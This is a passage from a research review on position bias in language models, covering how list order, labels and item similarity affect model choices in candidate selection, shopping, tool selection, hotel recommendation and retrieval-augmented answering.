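| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | HotpotQA | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | MIMIC | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | MIMIC | 98.5% | 77.5% |

The accuracy of GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, dropped further, to 68.0% with 320 diagnoses and 49.0% with 640. With 640, Qwen3-30B was right only about 9% of the time, and Phi-4-mini almost never. Step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, worked examples and comparing two candidates at a time sometimes made small models more accurate, but their accuracy still fell as the lists grew.

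Some decline is unavoidable, because a longer list is more likely to contain a convincing wrong answer. Lin and colleagues argue that the main cause was falling confidence in the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, the correct number scored higher than the strongest wrong number in shorter lists but lower in longer ones. However, when they measured probabilities instead of log-probabilities, the strongest wrong number gained probability, which probably contributed to the decline as well.

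Text length seems to matter less. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on HotpotQA and 8.5 points on MIMIC. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by up to 7 points. This test is not conclusive, because prompts with 160 candidates were much longer, at over 14,000 tokens for HotpotQA and over 18,000 for MIMIC. The classification task is better evidence, because accuracy still fell even though its 160 options took up only about 1,400 tokens.

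As the lists grew, the models' choices also moved towards the front, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The table divides the 160 diagnoses into five equal groups, so an unbiased model would take about 20% of its choices from each:

| Model | First 32 | Next 32 | Middle 32 | Next 32 | Last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
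| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

A preference this strong limits accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B chose one of the first 32 candidates 81% of the time, but only a fifth of the correct answers were among them. At least 61% of all its choices must therefore have been wrong, which limits its accuracy to 39%. The same calculation gives a limit of 51% for Phi-4-mini, but its actual accuracy was 9%, so position bias can't account for all of its errors. Causation may also run the other way, with a model falling back on early candidates when it can't tell which one is correct.

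To test the effect of position directly, Lin and colleagues kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved only the correct one. The later it came, the less often Llama-3.1-8B chose it, and the effect was larger in longer lists. In another test, they left out the correct candidate, recorded which wrong one the model chose, and then inserted the correct candidate at different positions. When it came late, the model was more likely to choose the same wrong candidate again, although some stronger models recovered slightly when the correct candidate was near the very end.

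With 80 HotpotQA candidates, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both mostly chose early ones, even though Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more of it to late candidates. An attention map alone is therefore a poor way to predict position bias.

Not all the models in the 2026 study by Bito and colleagues favoured the first items in a long list. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked films, late items reached the top five more often than early ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the tasks and models were different.

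### Splitting the list or shuffling it

Lin and colleagues tried two ways to improve the choice. *Hierarchical partitioning* splits the list into small groups, has the model choose a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. *Permutation-based inference* shows the model the whole list in several random orders. If different orders produce different winners, the method has the model compare those winners in a final prompt rather than averaging the results.

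Lin and colleagues report gains of roughly 20 percentage points for both methods on HotpotQA and MIMIC with 160 candidates. Their detailed figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA are somewhat less even:

| Method | Accuracy | Prompts per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

The total of 42 prompts is consistent with groups of five, which would need 32 prompts in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1 in the next three. These prompts took less time than the shuffled orders because they were short and the computer could process many of them together.

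The gain from shuffling is uncertain. Lin and colleagues repeated the method on the same model, task and list length with five sets of random orders, and reported an average accuracy of 54.4%. That is 22 points below the figure in the table and lower than the accuracy with a single prompt. They do not explain the difference.

When candidates are compared in groups, a correct one that loses in its first group can't return, and elimination becomes more likely as the number of rounds grows. Shuffling usually keeps the correct candidate among the winners, but the model still has to recognise it in the final comparison. Both methods end with a much shorter list, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of position bias.

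### What happens when only the numbers change

There is good evidence that the models' preference for candidates at the front of the list came mostly from position rather than from low numbers. Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, so that the first of 160 candidates was number 160 and the last was number 1. The models' choices stayed concentrated at the front on all three tasks tested this way, whereas a preference for low numbers would have moved them to the back.

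The numbers may still have had an effect. A weaker label bias could have made the preference for items at the front somewhat stronger or weaker without reversing it. The reversed numbers also formed a series, so a model that favours whichever label begins a series would have kept choosing the first item. Li, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using numbers unrelated to position. With these numbers, ranking quality rose slightly for two models and fell for the third. Reversing the order of the candidates lowered it for all three.

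Some specially trained models react much more strongly to the labels. Na, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models*, tested two older rerankers with seven billion parameters. They either reversed the passages and left the numbers running from 1 to 20, or left the passages in place and reversed the numbers. These are the changes in average nDCG@10:

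| Model | Passages reversed | Numbers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr (2023) | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| FIRST (2024) | −5.9 | −2.7 |

RankZephyr's training included passages in shuffled order, which probably explains why it handled reversed passages so well. It did worse when the first passage was no longer number 1. This may be a bias toward low numbers, but it could also be an effect of the unfamiliar format, since randomly shuffling the numbers also lowered its score by 3.7 points.

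*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) reports a similar connection between label and position. Du and Liu fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, a 2023 model, to find the right candidate for a job among 15 résumés labelled A to O. It did very well when the right résumé came first and had the letter A. When they shuffled the letters, the first place lost its advantage, although accuracy still varied considerably between places. Their other results suggest that the combination of letter and place mattered, because A worked best in first place, D in fourth and G in seventh, although Du and Liu concluded that the advantage had come mainly from the letter A. The model seems to have learned to associate each letter with its usual place.

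Every item in these label experiments still had a number or letter, which the models had to use in their answers. Reversing or scrambling the labels can show that a preference doesn't follow them, but not how a model would choose without labels. The sample prompt in the 2025 study by Bito and colleagues lists film titles after identical dashes instead of numbers or letters. The order of the films still affected the rankings, but the study had no numbered version for comparison, so it can't show whether removing the numbers changed the size of the effect.

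## Choosing one item from an unlabelled list

Taking the numbers off a list does not remove the advantage of coming first. In a 2025 shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues, three models read eight products in a plain JSON array, and all three favoured certain positions. Models that choose among tools by name also show strong position bias. But in similar experiments with hotels and songs, most models showed almost no position bias. These differences seem to depend more on how close the items are in quality than on whether they have labels.

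### Eight products in a JSON array

The experiment imitates a shop that sends its catalogue to an agent as data instead of showing it a web page. The agent saw each product's title, price, rating, number of reviews and any badges, but no picture. It had to buy something, such as a mousepad, for a person with no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each made 4,000 choices, 500 in each product category, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made 100 per category. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

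For every trial, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products, so a good product was no more likely to come first than a bad one. They also randomly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned the badges, including "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

To separate the effect of position from everything else, they fitted a *conditional logit model*, which economists use to analyse choices from a set. It gives each product a score, U. The score is the sum of a term for the product's position, terms for its badges, price, rating and reviews, and a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product j out of eight is then

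P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈))

Each position term is relative to the last place, whose term is zero. If two products differ only in position, the other terms cancel out, and the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on their position terms.

Claude Sonnet 4's term for first place was 2.010. Since exp(2.010) is about 7.5, the model was 7.5 times as likely to choose a product in first place as an identical one in last place. If those were the only two options, it would choose the first 88% of the time (7.5 / (7.5 + 1)). GPT-4.1's term for first place was 1.078, which gives odds of 2.9 and a share of 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place most, with a term of 0.677, which gives odds of 2.0 over last place and a share of 66%.

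The coefficients also show how often each model would choose each place if all eight products were identical. An unbiased model would choose each place 12.5% of the time:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% | 16% | 16% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 11% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 11% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 14% | 22% | 8% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 11% |

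Claude's preference declined almost steadily down the list, while GPT-4.1 favoured first place and showed little preference among the rest. Gemini made fewer choices, so its figures are less certain, and only third place differed significantly from last.

Position matters less when one product is clearly better. Claude's scores rose by 9.701 for every extra star in a product's rating. The next table uses this figure to predict how often Claude would choose the better-rated of two products that are otherwise equal, one in first place and the other in last:

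| Rating advantage | Better product is last | Better product is first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 88% |
| 0.1 stars | 26% | 95% |
| 0.2 stars | 48% | 98% |
| 0.5 stars | 94% | 99.9% |

Being listed first therefore affected Claude's choices about as much as an extra fifth of a star in a product's rating. A product in first place could cost about 2.2 times as much as the same product in last place and Claude would still choose it as often. For GPT-4.1, the factor was about 1.6. The "Overall Pick" badge had a stronger effect on both models than moving a product from last place to first.

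### Telling the model to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra instruction: "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." In a third version, they also told the model that the user was price sensitive. The shares below again follow from the coefficients and assume eight identical products:

| Model and its favourite place | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
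|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, first | 30% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, first | 27% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, third | 22% | 18% | 16% |

The instruction alone had little effect. Claude's term for first place fell only slightly, from 2.010 to 1.947, while its terms for the middle places fell further, so the predicted share of choices going to first place rose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini became slightly less biased.

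Mentioning the user's concern about price helped much more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini no longer had a statistically significant preference for the positions they had favoured. Claude still preferred the first position, but that advantage now offset a price difference of only about 20%. Giving the model a clear criterion to decide by seems to work better than warning it about position.

The preferred place also depended on the format. In a parallel experiment, the same agents saw a picture of a web page with two rows of four products. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the second and third places in the top row to the top left corner, although it had favoured first place in the JSON array. GPT-4.1 favoured the top left corner, which matches its preference in the array.

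A preference can also change when a company updates its model. On the web page, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly disfavoured the top row, but the final version favoured it. This preference nearly doubled between August and September 2025, from 0.344 to 0.659, although the model's name stayed the same.

### The number in the reply

The published prompt template has only a placeholder for the product data, so it does not show whether each product's entry included a rank or index. Even if no entry did, the model still had to include the product's number in its reply, so a tendency to write "1" could look like a preference for the first position.

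However, a preference for the digit 1 cannot explain all of the results. Claude chose second and third place about four times as often as last place, and Gemini chose third place most often. A general preference for low numbers could still explain most of Claude's pattern, but it did not explain the preference for early items that Lin and colleagues found in other models.

The JSON experiment therefore shows that removing the numbers from the prompt does not by itself prevent a preference for certain positions in the list. It does not show what happens when the model must reply with the title alone. Experiments on tools and hotels come closer to testing this, because the model names the item it chooses.

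### Five tools that do the same job

An agent that needs a weather forecast may have several tools that can provide one. It calls a tool by writing the tool's name, so its reply doesn't need a list number.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, assembled ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for such tools. The tools in each group did the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting. Each group came with 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. The model received the tools' names and descriptions, reasoned briefly and called one. In the paper's illustration of the prompt, every tool is marked with the same bullet.

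The model received every request five times. Between runs, the tools moved along by one place in a cyclic rotation, so each tool came first once. Blankenstein and colleagues then compared the model's choices with an even split, using the *total variation distance*. If the K tools in a group have shares p₁ to p_K, the distance is

½ × (|p₁ − 1/K| + |p₂ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

Suppose a model calls one tool 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. The first share is 40 percentage points away from an even 20%, and the others are 10 points away. These differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is 40, so the distance is 0.4. To make the split even, 40% of the calls would have to go to different tools. The maximum distance with five tools is 0.8.

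They calculated one distance for the tools and another for the positions, and the rotation keeps the two apart. A model that always calls the first tool in the list ends up calling every tool equally often, so its tool distance is 0 and its position distance is 0.8. A model that always calls the same tool, wherever it is, has the opposite values. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Model | Tool distance | Position distance |
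|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| ToolLLaMA (2023) | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

All seven models had a position bias, generally towards tools near the start of the list, and DeepSeek's was the largest. If only one position had received more than its even share of calls, DeepSeek would have called the tool there about 70% of the time.

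This is strong evidence that position bias persists even when neither the prompt nor the reply contains numbers. A tool's name is also a kind of label, but it moves with the tool, so a preference for a name increases the tool distance without changing the position distance.

Position bias was usually strong in groups where the model had no favourite tool, and weak where it had one. When a model almost always calls the same tool, the rotation spreads its calls evenly over the positions, which hides any preference for first place. A low position distance therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores order.

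Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling the tools' descriptions changed models' choices more, and more consistently, than replacing or shuffling the tools' names. Models most often called the tool whose description was closest in meaning to the request, though the features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each tool.

Larger models were less biased than smaller ones, and more randomness in the output also reduced the bias a little, but neither eliminated it. Rewording the instructions changed which tools the models favoured, but they still favoured some over others.

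### Filtering the tools and picking one at random

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a small model, Qwen3-14B, first picks out the tools that can handle the request. A program then selects one of them at random, so the order of the list can't affect this last step.

In a test on 1,000 requests, each with two to five suitable tools, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of all the suitable ones. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of the requests. When two tools were suitable, it kept only 77% of them, compared with 96% when four were. With the filter, GPT-4.1 mini spread its calls much more evenly among tools, although one weather tool still received fewer than its share.

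The order of the list could still influence which suitable tools the filter leaves out. The method also works only when the remaining items are interchangeable. Two weather services may be interchangeable, but search results usually differ at least a little, and a random draw would ignore those differences.

### Two listings with the same text

*Advertising to Agents* describes an even simpler test, in which GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models, had to call one of two tools. Each model called the first-listed tool in about 86% of trials, even though the two listings were identical.

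The gap changed when the listings gave the models something to decide by. In the table, a positive number means that the model favoured the first tool and a negative one that it favoured the second:

| Difference between the listings | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | +72 | +72 |
| Different but equivalent, with no praise | +47 | +78 |
| Only one covers the region or language that the task needs | 0 | 0 |
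| One has too low a numerical limit but comes with praise | −71 | −14 |

When a tool lacked the necessary coverage, neither model ever chose it, so the order of the listings made no difference. Numerical limits were harder to judge. In one task, which was to email 120 people, one tool could send to only three recipients and the other to 500. When the weaker tool's listing also contained praise, GPT-5.4-nano strongly favoured whichever tool was listed second.

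This reversal is difficult to explain by a fixed preference for first place. The direction of a model's position bias can apparently depend on what the items say, so a test with identical listings may not predict how the model behaves with real ones. (The comparison between types of listing was not part of the original plan for the study, and GPT-5.4-mini's results cover fewer kinds of tool.)

A clearer format reduced the effect of order. When the tools' limits appeared in separate fields with no sales language, GPT-5.4-nano's gap shrank from −71 to −20 points and GPT-5.4-mini's from −14 to 0. GPT-5.4-nano also chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. Part of the improvement came from removing the sales language. Structured data such as JSON may help when it makes an important difference easier to see, but not when the entries are equally good.

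Praise could also matter more than position. GPT-5.4-nano chose a heavily praised tool in second place 98% of the time, but a plain one in first place only 76% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 82% and 86%, so praise and first place had about the same effect. In a list of five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini always chose the one with a sales pitch, wherever it appeared.

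### Hotels identified by name

The experiment that comes closest to a list without position labels found much weaker effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) showed twelve models five hotels at a time and asked which one a traveller should book. Each description began with an invented name, such as Hotel Marlowe, and the model had to reply with the exact name. Neither the prompt nor the reply contained a number or letter marking a hotel's position.

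Each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment. Baig and colleagues randomised the order of the hotels along with their names, ratings, prices, reviews and other features. Averaged over all the models, a hotel's chance of a recommendation changed as follows when it was not first:

| Place in the list | Change compared with first place, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Second | −2.1 |
| Third | −2.4 |
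| Fourth | −3.6 |
| Fifth | −3.7 |

The models recommended the first hotel about 22% of the time and the last about 19%, where an even split would give 20%. Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as a price cut of $12 a night. A rating of 4.7 stars instead of 3.9 raised its chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points.

Even this small average may overstate the bias of a typical model. Most of the twelve models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured first place by about 26 points. That one result accounts for about 2.2 points of the 2.9-point average advantage of first place over the other four places. The other eleven models would then have averaged less than one point. They included Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are more recent than the models in the JSON experiment.

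Baig and colleagues also rewrote some of the descriptions as web search results, each with the name of a made-up review site. This changed none of the effects they measured by more than 1.3 percentage points. The result is encouraging for search tools, although the texts were still short hotel descriptions with the same facts in the same order.

The models' own explanations would not have revealed the bias, because at most 0.7% of the reasons they gave mentioned a hotel's place in the list. Shuffling the list is therefore a much better test for the bias than reading an agent's reasons.

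Baig and colleagues also labelled the hotels A to E, assigning the letters independently of position, to test whether the models preferred certain letters or certain positions. They had planned to use the probabilities of the letters, but none of the models provided them, so the size of any label bias remains unknown.

### Forty-eight numbered songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines how models influence one another when they recommend songs. One part of the study had no social influence and also serves as a test of position bias. Each agent saw 48 numbered song titles in random order and gave the numbers of four whose lyrics it wanted to read. Each of the 13 models played 1,440 agents with different backgrounds and tastes in music.

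Most of the models chose about equally often from every part of the list. The exceptions were Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, which modestly preferred early titles. Since 1,440 agents made four choices each, an even spread would give each place 120 choices, typically give or take about 11 by chance. A small bias at any one place could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a preference as strong as Claude Sonnet 4's in the JSON experiment, where first place received more than twice its even share, would have been obvious.

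People showed a much stronger preference for early titles than the models did. The human data came from Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which participants listened to songs and decided which to download. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people rarely read to the end of a list of 48 titles, while a model processes all of it. The comparison is approximate, because the people heard different songs and could choose how many to try.

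### Opening a result before choosing it

In the experiments so far, the model received all the information about every item at once. A search agent often sees only a list of short entries and must decide which ones to open. Position can then affect both which entries the agent opens and which of those it chooses.

A bias in which results an agent opens is enough to change its final choice. Suppose an agent opens the first result in 90% of sessions and a result in the middle in 60%. If it then has a 20% chance of choosing any result it has opened, it chooses the first result in 18% of sessions and the middle one in 12%. A count of its final choices would show a position bias even though the agent treated the results it opened equally.

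Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, examined both stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. The agents opened more listings than human shoppers. They were less likely to open lower-ranked listings, but this effect was smaller than in people. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to open listings in the middle of the page.

Position affected the agents' final choice mainly when they were set to low reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the disadvantage of being in the middle of the list for every model that showed this disadvantage. Wadi and Ma conclude that a product's visible features may influence agents more than its place on the page, and that the risk of position bias depends partly on an agent's settings.

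### Why the results differ

The experiments with immediate choices differ in several ways that could affect position bias:

| Items | Label in the prompt | Reply | Differences between items | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight products | No number in the template | Number and title | Price, rating, reviews and badges | Strong in two models, weaker in the third |
| Five tools | Name | Name | Same job, different descriptions | Substantial in most models |
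| Two tool listings | Varied by study | Tool call | None in the strictest test | Very strong in two small models |
| Five hotels | Name | Name | Large differences in price and rating | Almost none in most models |
| 48 songs | Number | Four numbers | Titles, matched to different tastes | Almost none in most models |

Position-linked labels are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong position bias. The songs had numbers in both the prompt and the reply, yet most models showed no clear position bias. The five tools had no numbers in either, and the models still favoured some positions. The product numbers in the JSON experiment may still have contributed to the bias there.

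The similarity of the items is a better explanation. The strongest biases appeared when the model had little or no reason to prefer one item. But the hotels differed by up to 0.8 stars and $120 a night, and most of the models that faced the same choice five times gave the same answer every time. With differences that large, a slight preference for a position in the list would rarely change which hotel the model chose.

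Two models appear in several of the experiments, so differences between models are less likely to be the only reason the results differ. GPT-4o always chose the first of two neutral tool listings but spread its song choices over the whole list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the second of two neutral listings, but it was not among the models that noticeably preferred early songs, and it was not the one outlier in the hotel test. The tasks also differed in length and number of choices, so closeness may not be the only cause.

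Some of the contrast comes from how researchers report their results. The 30% and 4% figures for Claude Sonnet 4's first and last places are predictions for eight identical products, while the gap of about four points between the first and last hotels is an average over lists in which one hotel was often clearly better. The same bias would look larger by the first measure than by the second. An evaluator of a search agent would need both measures, because some searches return one obviously best result and others return several equally good ones.

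Reasoning effort also matters, but a short explanation is not a substitute for long reasoning. The models in the tool experiment reasoned briefly before each call and still had a strong position bias. In the hotel experiment, asking for the reason before the choice instead of after it changed the measured effects by at most 0.8 percentage points. Wadi and Ma found a benefit from a higher effort setting, which lets a model reason about the options for longer before choosing one.

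## Answering from retrieved documents in different orders

A search agent often has to answer a question from documents that a search system has put into its prompt, rather than choose one of them. Researchers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. If the question is when the United States last hosted the Olympics, the model replies "2002", not "document 2". A preference for a particular letter or number as a label therefore can't directly decide the answer, even when the documents are numbered.

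Labels could still have an indirect effect. A model might give more weight to a document marked "1" than to one marked "9", and a model that has to cite its sources must again write labels. Order is the more obvious concern. When models choose products or tools, position bias affects which item they pick. In RAG it affects accuracy, because whether a model answers correctly may depend on where the useful document appears.

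### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence is from 2023, when researchers gave models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the list. This is the answer-moving test with documents in place of answer options. Accuracy was highest when the useful document was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in between, so plotting accuracy against position gave a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. This pattern became known as *lost in the middle*. The influence that Herasimchyk and colleagues later measured in ordinary text was also often greatest at the two ends.

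### One useful document among twenty

All the models in the 2023 experiment are obsolete, but Li and colleagues repeated it with newer ones in four languages. Each prompt contained 20 documents followed by a question. The document with the answer was in place 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the other 19 were random documents from the same dataset. Each model answered 500 questions per language, five times each. These are the position gaps, in percentage points:

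| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The English gaps range from 2.1 to 6.8 points, far below the 20 points of GPT-3.5. Six of the eight are under 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If moving the useful document changed whether a model was right on one question in ten, without favouring any position, the typical gap with 500 questions and five positions would still be about 2.3 points. But most models followed the U shape, and chance alone would not produce the same shape so often.

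The average gap was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese, and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models generally have smaller gaps, but this doesn't hold in Arabic, where Qwen3-235B and both DeepSeek models had gaps more than twice as large as Qwen3-8B's.

Some of the gaps were much smaller than on the lettered exam questions in the same study. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese, for example, was 2.7 points with retrieved documents and 20.8 points on the exam questions. Much of the exam bias may have come from having to reply with a letter, but the two tests also used different questions and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

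Both DeepSeek models' accuracy varied less across positions in thinking mode. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in more positions with thinking than without. In 38% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting information in the documents. In another 28%, it had cited several documents but missed the most relevant one. The remaining 34% had no clear explanation. Long reasoning seems to help partly because the model compares the documents before it answers.

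Results were less reassuring for questions about images. *BERAG* (2026) describes a test that gave models 20 retrieved documents and moved the correct one from the first four places to the next four, and so on, using the same 256 questions each time. Qwen2-VL, from 2024, did poorly when the correct document was in places 5 to 12, as in the original experiment. The newer Qwen3-VL was more accurate overall but still did much better when the correct document was among the first four. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, which tested four models with three kinds of irrelevant document, also found that the weak spot is not always in the middle. The pattern depended on the number of documents and the kind of irrelevant document.

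### Misleading passages benefit from position too

The irrelevant documents matter because real search results are rarely random. A search for a fact returns many pages that are about the right subject but lack the answer or suggest a wrong one. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) examined how the position of these misleading passages affects the answer. They tested four open models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on English factual questions from three benchmarks, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the answers.

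They first measured how misleading each irrelevant passage was. The model received the question with that passage alone and an instruction to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The passage's *distracting effect* is then

1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

If the model is 98% likely to abstain, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.02 and does little harm, whereas a 2% chance of abstaining gives an effect of 0.98. Cuconasu and colleagues called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones.

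One of their examples is the question of when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The expected answer is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City, and the second of five passages contained it. A hard distractor listed only the Summer Games held in the country, most recently in Atlanta in 1996. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 1996 when this distractor came fifth and 2002 when it came third, although the passage with the correct answer stayed second.

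The same pattern appeared across many questions. With ten passages, a hard distractor at the beginning or end of the list had a distracting effect of 36 to 44%, compared with 28 to 34% in the middle. The places where Qwen made the best use of a relevant passage were thus also the places where a misleading one did the most damage. The next table shows Qwen's accuracy with five passages, one of which was relevant:

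| Other passages | Relevant one 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak distractors | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

With only weak distractors, the position gap was 3.7 points. Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points when it came third and 7.4 points when it came fifth, so its presence mattered much more than its position. However, when the relevant passage came fourth, Qwen did slightly better with the hard distractor fifth than third.

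The passages in these prompts were always numbered in order, from "Document[1]" to "Document[5]". The model answered with a fact, not a passage number, so a preference for writing "5" can't explain the results. The experiment doesn't rule out that the number beside a passage affected how much weight the model gave it.

### Why the effect can shrink with real search results

Cuconasu and colleagues then gave the models the top five passages from a real search system, without checking whether any of them was relevant. They compared five orders: the search system's ranking, the reverse of that ranking (which put the top-ranked passage last, next to the question), a random order, and two orders based on the earlier measurements of each model's position bias. One of these two put the highest-ranked passages where the model made the best use of relevant text. For Qwen, the top-ranked passage came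 fifth and the second-ranked came first. The other put the highest-ranked passages where a misleading passage would do the least harm.

This table shows the accuracy for the strongest search system, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Order of the five passages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 68.5% | 65.8% | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| Best last | 71.3% | 68.0% | 69.6% | 74.4% |
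| Random | 71.0% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Best where relevant text helps most | 71.7% | 67.3% | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| Best where misleading text harms least | 70.8% | 66.2% | 69.3% | 75.5% |

None of the orders differed significantly from random order. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to search systems ranking relevant and misleading passages by the same signs of relevance, which puts both near the top. With search systems that match text by meaning, more than 60% of the questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results. An order that moves the top results into favoured positions therefore promotes misleading passages along with useful ones, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

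This explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate it. Real results can contain several relevant passages, so that at least one is likely to be well placed in any order. They can also contain no relevant passages, in which case changing the order won't help. Either would shrink the effect even if no passage were misleading.

The effect also shrank more for some models than for others. The best and worst orders differed by only 0.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B but by 3.2 points for Qwen, nearly as much as Qwen's 3.7-point gap in the controlled test. The usual order, with the best passage first, had the lowest score or tied for it for all four models. This is weak evidence, because the differences are small and the models answered the same questions. Still, it gives no reason to think that putting the best result first helps a model the way it helps a person who stops reading early.

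A model can also be sensitive to document order even when its average accuracy stays similar, because a new order may correct some answers and spoil as many others. *Stable-RAG* (2026) aims to reduce these order-dependent errors by running a model on several orders of the same documents and training it to give the same correct answer for all of them.

### Longer lists and documents that belong in sequence

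Cuconasu and colleagues tested only five and ten passages, because further results rarely added anything relevant. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) reports that placing the highest-scoring passages at the beginning and end improved accuracy significantly, particularly when there were many passages. Nearly the same ordering brought no benefit with five passages. The length of the list may explain the disagreement, since a longer list has more middle positions, where a model can miss a useful passage.

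Order can also help a model for reasons unrelated to bias. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) tested retrieval of 128-token extracts from one long text. Keeping the extracts in their original sequence, instead of sorting them by relevance, made little difference with eight extracts. With 128 extracts, it raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B on open questions from 38.4 to 44.4 out of 100, and with 192 extracts it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 81.2% to 88.7%. A story or an argument is easier to follow in sequence, so the original order carries information that a model should use. A difference in results between two orders is evidence of position bias only when the order carries no meaning, as with independent web pages in random order.

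### Small samples and different search systems

*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) examines disagreements like these by repeating earlier experiments on document order with newer models. Its first finding is that small sets of questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of order. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points with 100 questions, 2.0 points with 500 and 1.2 points with 1,500. Comparing orders on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a difference of two or three points on a few hundred questions is still hard to interpret.

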